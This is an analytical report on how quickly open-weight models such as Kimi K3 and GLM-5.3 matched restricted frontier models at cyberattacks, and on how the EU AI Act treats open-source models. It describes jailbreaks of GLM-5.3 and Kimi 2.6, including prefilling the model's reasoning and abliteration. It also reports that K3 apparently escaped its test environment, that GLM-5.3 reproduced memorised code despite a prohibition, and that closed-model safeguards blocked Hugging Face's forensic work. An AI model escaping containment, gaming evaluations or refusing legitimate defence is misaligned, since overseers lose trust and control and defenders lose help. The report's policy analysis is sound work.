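In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw, or vulnerability, to make a computer do what an attacker wants. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability and therefore gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders were meant to find and fix flaws in critical software before malicious users had a comparable tool, and they found more than 10,000.

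Anthropic made two versions of its next-generation model: Claude Fable 5, which has cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos 5, which does not. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On 3 September it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers and said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Since the public can use Astra itself, the restriction works only as long as users fail to get past those refusals.

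Rival companies shortened Anthropic's head start before any open-weight model did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its release helped attackers less than publishing its weights would have.

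### Kimi K3: size and hardware

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot met that deadline.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only a small part of them at a time. The technical description in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 specialised blocks, called experts, of which the model selects 16 for each token, along with two that every token passes through. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed format that takes about half a byte each:

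2.8 × 10^12 weights × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3 would fill 18 of the 80-gigabyte processors that gpt-oss-120b runs on, with almost no memory left for computation. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists Blackwell, a line of data-centre chips, as the supported hardware. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent such machines, but a hobbyist could not run K3 at home.

### What Moonshot claimed and what governments measured

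Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. It also said K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reported. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind those two models on many benchmarks. NVIDIA lists Moonshot's training and testing data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether K3 was trained on some of the test questions.

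K3 did much worse in the outside test of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested the hosted version of K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison to measure those models' full capabilities.

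One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the fault to running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. But K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

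The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that K3 was further from finishing than its average suggests, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge.

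K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

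The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule anyway, so the outside testing informed the public without delaying the release.

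Tech Policy Press cites cybersecurity researchers who said that K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke the earlier Kimi 2.6 by getting it to respond as though it were running in a safe test environment. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no answer.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results may come from distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. If so, restricting a model might also lengthen the lag, because competitors can't train on output they never see. GLM-5.3 is some evidence that any such effect is limited.

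### GLM-5.3 reaches the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks. It wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access during that time, according to Tse and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the most dangerous abilities. Z.ai also planned to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce that restriction only on the service it runs itself.

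Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to additional training after the main run, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. This supports the warning by Seger and colleagues that further training can add dangerous abilities to an already public model, though few outsiders could have trained GLM-5.2 as well as Z.ai did.

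The table separates Z.ai's own figures, which nobody has independently verified, from those of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Irregular, which tests the security of AI models.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
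| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

Z.ai found GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, while Anthropic found it close to the older Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true because Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on the test of taking full control of a program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

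Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe free Chinese models as dangerous. But EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had evaluated. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model than GLM-5.3's, although The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that it trailed the leading American models.

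Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding software flaws came from memorised code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code recalled from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Recalling the original code lets a model spot what has changed, but it doesn't help find an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular prohibited it. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

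GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. A deceptive prompt got past them in 64% of Anthropic's attempts, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also made an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which refused only 6% of harmful requests. Irregular didn't need any of these methods because the model refused none of its tasks.

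Hardware is less of an obstacle with GLM-5.3 Flash than with K3, because Flash has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and required no hardware from the user.

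### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the open-closed lag by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the earliest leading closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK's AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

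Its main evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen require only a general technical background, and eight require an expert with a decade or more of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI also ran each model ten times on the simulated company network that it later used for K3.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was roughly six months older. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the overall lag at about four months in May 2026. A study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind in offensive cyber ability.

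| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks, reported by EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | Leading US models | About 4 months |

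AISI's range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

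The lag also depends on how well the tester uses the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets, but that better supporting software closed most of the gap. Dual Use's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in a test based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including one at a large American bank. A skilled attacker may therefore wait less than four months for a useful open-weight equivalent on some tasks.

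Price can matter to attackers as much as a model's ability. One full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, though repeated runs help little if the model always fails at the same step.

### How long a restriction protects

If nobody steals the restricted model and its safeguards hold, attackers get its abilities either when the developer lifts the restriction or when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whichever happens first:

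protection = the shorter of (length of the restriction, open-closed lag)

The lag for Mythos Preview can now be estimated directly. Anthropic announced the model in April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. If the two models are about equally good at building exploits, as Anthropic's tests suggest, restricting Mythos Preview provided between four and five months of protection. A two-year restriction would not have extended that protection, but opening the model to everyone without safeguards after two months would have ended it early. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so by the same formula that restriction could provide at most two weeks of protection.

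OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between early January and early April 2027. If the lag returned to the 6 to 10 months of 2025, this would shift to between March and July 2027. These dates rest on several assumptions:

- The lag measured on earlier models also applies to Astra. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.
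- Competitors could not start learning from Astra before its release, and OpenAI keeps its full cyber abilities restricted throughout.
- A developer that matches Astra publishes the weights immediately. A longer hold than Z.ai's would add time, as might China's draft rules on exporting AI technology.
- Attackers can afford to run the model. If it is as large as K3, individuals will depend on rented servers.

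GLM-5.3 reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview within the expected time, which is some evidence for the first assumption. But it is one case, and the gap between GLM-5.3 and Astra was large in Irregular's tests.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that governments should plan around this interval, which she called an "adaptation buffer". The first company to develop a new ability spends heavily on it, and others then reproduce it for less and less money. Trying to stop this spread permanently would require intrusive control over computers and research. Toner thought it more realistic to treat the leading models as a warning of what everyone will soon have and to use the remaining time to prepare. NTIA had described a similar "policymaking runway" in 2024, but it wanted time to decide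 whether to restrict a model, while Toner wanted time to make society less vulnerable to it.

For software, preparing mostly means finding and patching flaws, and a few months can be enough for much of this work. Glasswing's defenders found their 10,000 flaws within about five months. Each patch protects every user who installs it, and browsers and hosted services can deliver patches to nearly all their users quickly. If GLM-5.3 tends to find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, defenders will already have removed many of them from updated software before attackers use it to search.

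But after defenders find a flaw, somebody still has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and distribute it, and then the owner of each machine has to install it. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 had identified more than 2,400 vulnerabilities by its launch, according to The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026). Many open-source projects that receive such reports have only a few volunteers to deal with them. Defenders also don't find all the flaws on the first day. If they find them at a steady rate over a four-month buffer, they have an average of only two months left to get each flaw repaired and the repair installed.

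Whether that is enough depends largely on how fast people install updates. Suppose a fix is ready at the start of the buffer, and each month half of the remaining unpatched machines install it. About 6% (0.5^4) are still vulnerable after four months, and less than 1% after seven. If only a tenth install it each month, as might happen with factory equipment or old routers, about 66% (0.9^4) are still vulnerable after four months and 48% after seven. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how the same buffer could be ample for a browser and far too short for a hospital's older machines.

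Publishing a fix can increase the danger for people who install it late, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Anthropic's $20.40 exploit started from public information about known flaws. Someone with GLM-5.3 Flash therefore doesn't have to find a new flaw to attack a computer that has missed an update. The small, weakly defended networks that K3 could attack on its own are also the least likely to have staff who install updates promptly.

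A few months can therefore be enough time to protect well-maintained software against the flaws that one particular model finds. Defenders will have to repeat this work for each stronger model, and Mythos 5 and Astra arrived before the buffer from Mythos Preview had done much to protect slowly updated machines. Because the lag is short, AISI repeats the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-based defences. Basic measures such as separating parts of a network also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

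### Defenders outside the vetted group

During the buffer, only defenders who have been given access can use the restricted model. Z.ai criticised Anthropic's approach for this reason, arguing that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, CNA reports. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai also announced a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to GLM-5.3.

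Hugging Face had a related problem when it investigated the July 2026 break-in. CBS News reported that safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, blocked its work. Reverse engineering an attacker's code, which means taking it apart to see how it works, is hard to distinguish from preparing an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. It could change their safeguards, and running them on its own machines would also have let it keep the evidence private.

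A vetting programme could have helped if Hugging Face had joined before the attack or could have joined within hours. Developers can make such programmes larger and faster, but this increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Open-weight models avoid the problem because they are available to everyone, including attackers.

The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a model like Mythos 5. Hugging Face carried out its investigation before GLM-5.3 existed, so it managed with open-weight models that were months behind the leading closed ones. Other defenders may often be able to do the same. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found in June that GLM-5.2 performed about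 as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 was much further behind at building exploits, which attackers need more than investigators do.

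## The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, because anyone can already inspect their models. The exemption does not cover models capable enough to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Their developers must take the same safety measures as developers of closed models, but several of these measures require control over the weights, which nobody has after they are published.

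### The duties of every provider

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. As a rule of thumb, it counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* equates that compute threshold with the amount typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 30 times as much, while the small models in the *Deep Ignorance* study fall below the threshold.

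The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market, wherever the provider is based. A Chinese laboratory that uploads weights for Europeans to download therefore has duties under the Act.

| Duty | Model that is not open source | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
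|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
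| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Most of these duties are in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Article 54 covers the representative, and Article 55 covers the safety duties. The AI Office can ask to see the technical documentation, which describes how the developer built, trained and tested the model. The documentation for other companies explains what the model can and cannot do.

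The reasons for the waiver are in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles. According to recital 102, a model is highly transparent if its weights, its architecture and information about its use are public. Recital 104 adds that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained it on or whether they respected copyright. Open-source developers must therefore still summarise their training content and have a copyright policy that honours rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

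This reasoning also explains why systemic risk ends the exemption. A transparent model can still help someone attack a power grid, so under recital 104 openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model from the rest of the Act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. According to recital 112, this notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder to secure after publication.

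Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a medical program built around a model. Free and open-source systems fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or come under the transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. A programmer who publishes a free chatbot interface may have few obligations under the Act, while the company whose model runs inside it still needs a copyright policy.

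### What counts as free and open-source

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. To qualify for the exemption, a model must meet conditions on its licence, what its developer makes public, and payment.

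The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists restrictions that disqualify a licence: limiting the model to research or non-commercial use, prohibiting redistribution, capping the number of users, or requiring a separate commercial licence for certain uses. A licence may still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms.

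Meta's licences fail this test. The original LLaMA licence ruled out commercial use, and the licences for Llama 2 and its successors require the largest companies to ask for a separate licence. This requirement hardly affects ordinary users, but it still disqualifies the licences because it lets Meta turn away its main competitors, so not everyone has the right to use the models.

In May 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines, the Open Source Initiative urged it to take this view. It wrote that a few very large companies were calling their models open source while using licence terms to hold back competition, so that a model was free only until a business wanted to compete with its developer. Its examples were the special licence for successful companies and Meta's ban on using Llama to train other AI systems.

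Restrictions meant to prevent harm get more lenient treatment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a licence may contain specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on building weapons with a model might qualify. Meta's ban on military use would be harder to defend, since Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

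The developer also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so the EU's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. DeepSeek released the March 2025 version of V3 under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, but kept the training data private. That release meets the Act's test but not the Open Source Initiative's definition. BLOOM might also meet the Act's test, because some or all of its licence's restrictions on use may count as reasonable safety terms.

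Finally, the developer may not charge for the model. This rules out charging businesses even if academics can use the model for free. Recital 103 also treats paid technical support, services on a software platform, and the use of personal data for most purposes other than improving the software as forms of payment. It makes an exception for transactions between very small companies. Hosting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as payment.

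Many developers of open-weight models earn money by selling access to a hosted copy, as Z.ai does. The guidelines distinguish services that people must buy to use the model from optional ones. If the free download is complete and works without the paid service, the developer can probably keep the exemption.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

A model poses a systemic risk under Article 51 if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to define in law, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard.

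By the formula given earlier, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The presumption therefore covers Llama, and Meta would owe the full set of duties even if it switched to a licence with no restrictions.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so training after the main run counts toward it. Developers now do more of this later training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The formula for the main run therefore gives only a minimum, and a model that is below the threshold after its main run can later cross it without changing size.

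OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below 10^25 as well. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours of training. If each processor averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for its type, the total was

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

On this estimate, EU law did not require the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran before publishing the model.

Articles 51 and 52 allow the presumption to be corrected in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most capable, and if the Commission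 agrees, the extra duties end. Meta would now have a decent argument for Llama 3.1 405B, because the leading models have improved greatly since its release in July 2024.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Orrick notes that they don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if that isn't feasible. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so it doesn't qualify for the extra time, and neither do Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

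### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning an open-weight model may change it substantially, but the Commission treats the person who does it as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Even then, the provider's duties, such as describing the changes and the new training data, cover only the modification. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* also covers the guidelines' thresholds and open-source exemption.

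For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model further on roughly 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens takes about 500,000 times less compute. A modifier can also take on the systemic-risk duties if their additional training brings the total above 10^25 FLOP, but for DeepSeek-V3 that additional training would take twice as much compute as the original training.

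The rule protects ordinary users of open-weight models. A law firm that adapts a model to draft contracts should not have to produce the same paperwork as an AI laboratory. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 1/600 of the text needed to reach the rule's threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face therefore almost certainly have no provider other than the original developer.

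The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could afford to exceed the one-third threshold, since a third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per processor-hour. But a criminal group with that much money would be very unlikely to submit its documentation to EU regulators.

Small modifications can also add up. If five teams in turn each add a fifth of the original compute, they double the total, but none of them adds more than a third. Some changes require no training. Iozzo's experiments made open-weight models better at finding bugs partly through improved supporting software, which does not count as training compute.

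The developer of a model with systemic risk has to plan for modifications before releasing it, as the Code of Practice spells out. If the original model does not have systemic risk, neither its developer nor the modifier has a duty under these rules to test what the altered model can do. Other parts of the Act may still apply to a product built on the altered model. For instance, from 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so the ban applies to a kind of misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk. However, it does not remove the altered image generators already on people's laptops.

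### The Code of Practice before release

The Act states the safety duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

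The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, applies only to models with systemic risk. Many of its pre-release requirements suit open-weight models. Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks to a degree that fits how the developer plans to distribute the model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, much like OpenAI's team when it attacked gpt-oss. The developer must leave a safety margin in case people switch off safeguards, and may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Code's examples of safeguards include keeping the weights private at first.

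*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) interprets the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on their models, because monitoring models after release is so difficult. This is the sensible way to apply the Code.

One provision about timing works against that approach. A developer normally gives the AI Office a full report on the model's risks by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it first sends a shorter one explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office could still ask for changes to a hosted model after reading the full report, but if the model were open-weight, people could have been downloading the weights for up to three weeks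 by then.

### Duties that fit published weights badly

Developers have to keep monitoring a model after release, but for downloaded copies they don't have server logs, the most informative source.

The Code also suggests methods that work without a server, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of code repositories, known malware and public forums. Watching forums reveals little about the most capable attackers, as OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-2. However, independent researchers can study an open-weight model more easily than a closed one. The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators free access, and it accepts publishing the weights as one way to do this.

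A developer must protect its weights against theft by, at minimum, a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then download them, but it still matters during a staged release. If it had existed in 2023, it might have affected how Meta shared LLaMA with outside researchers, although it mainly concerns copies under the developer's control.

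The security duty also stops applying to any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. A single release can therefore lower the required security for closed models at other companies. This makes sense if the only concern is the capability a thief would gain, because the thief could download something better for free.

**Incident response.** Developers have to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which run from the moment they learn that their model was involved:

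- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. If someone uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer may learn of it from a newspaper or not at all. The report should also analyse the cause, including the inputs the attacker gave the model, which the developer of a downloaded model would have to get from the police or the attacker's computer. The Code asks only for information to the best of the developer's knowledge, so a report with very little detail could comply.

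The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, although those measures will not affect the attacker's copy.

A developer can skip outside evaluation and some reporting if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ in any other way that materially increases the risk, such as having weaker safeguards.

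The requirement about safeguards should stop a developer from using its own hosted model as the reference for an open-weight release, because the two would have different safeguards even if their weights and scores were identical. A developer could instead use an earlier open-weight model, preferably its own. To use a competitor's, it would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, and the weights alone don't provide that. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, which leaves open the problem of many small increases adding up.

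A reference model can lose its status, for example when researchers discover that it is more dangerous than they thought. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the full assessment. That delay is tolerable for a hosted model, but if the weights have already been published, the assessment would come too late for its most useful recommendation, which is not to publish them.

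### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a download

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

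The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If these measures were applied to models, their effects would be very different depending on who holds the weights.

| Measure | Hosted model | Model that people have downloaded |
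|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider blocks certain customers, countries or functions | The provider can change the licence of later versions, but people keep the copies they have |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model | The provider can take down its own files and ask other sites to do the same |
| Recall | The provider switches the model off for everyone | The provider can ask people to delete their copies, but cannot check whether they do |

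An order against an open-weight model could still have some effect, though mostly on people who were willing to follow the rules anyway. Companies in the EU would probably stop using a model the Commission declared unsafe, if only because their insurers and customers would object. Large hosting sites would probably remove it, which would deter casual users. But Article 93 is directed at the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it against a hosting site or a person with a copy. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of professional users.

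The Commission would have to act before these models' weights are published, and developers leave it little time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the hosted version, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's after about two weeks. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most safety evaluations. Unless the Commission starts testing during training, when the provider of a systemic-risk model is supposed to notify it, the weights will be public before it finishes. After publication, the AI Office can download the weights and test them without asking the provider for access.

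### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training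 content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests about training content matter most for ordinary open-source models because they concern duties that still apply under the exemption. A provider cannot answer them by pointing to its public weights. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the answers in October. It says the 30 or more companies answered questions about safety and security, which doesn't match Mondaq's account. The Commission has not named the companies, so it is unclear how many publish weights. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law.

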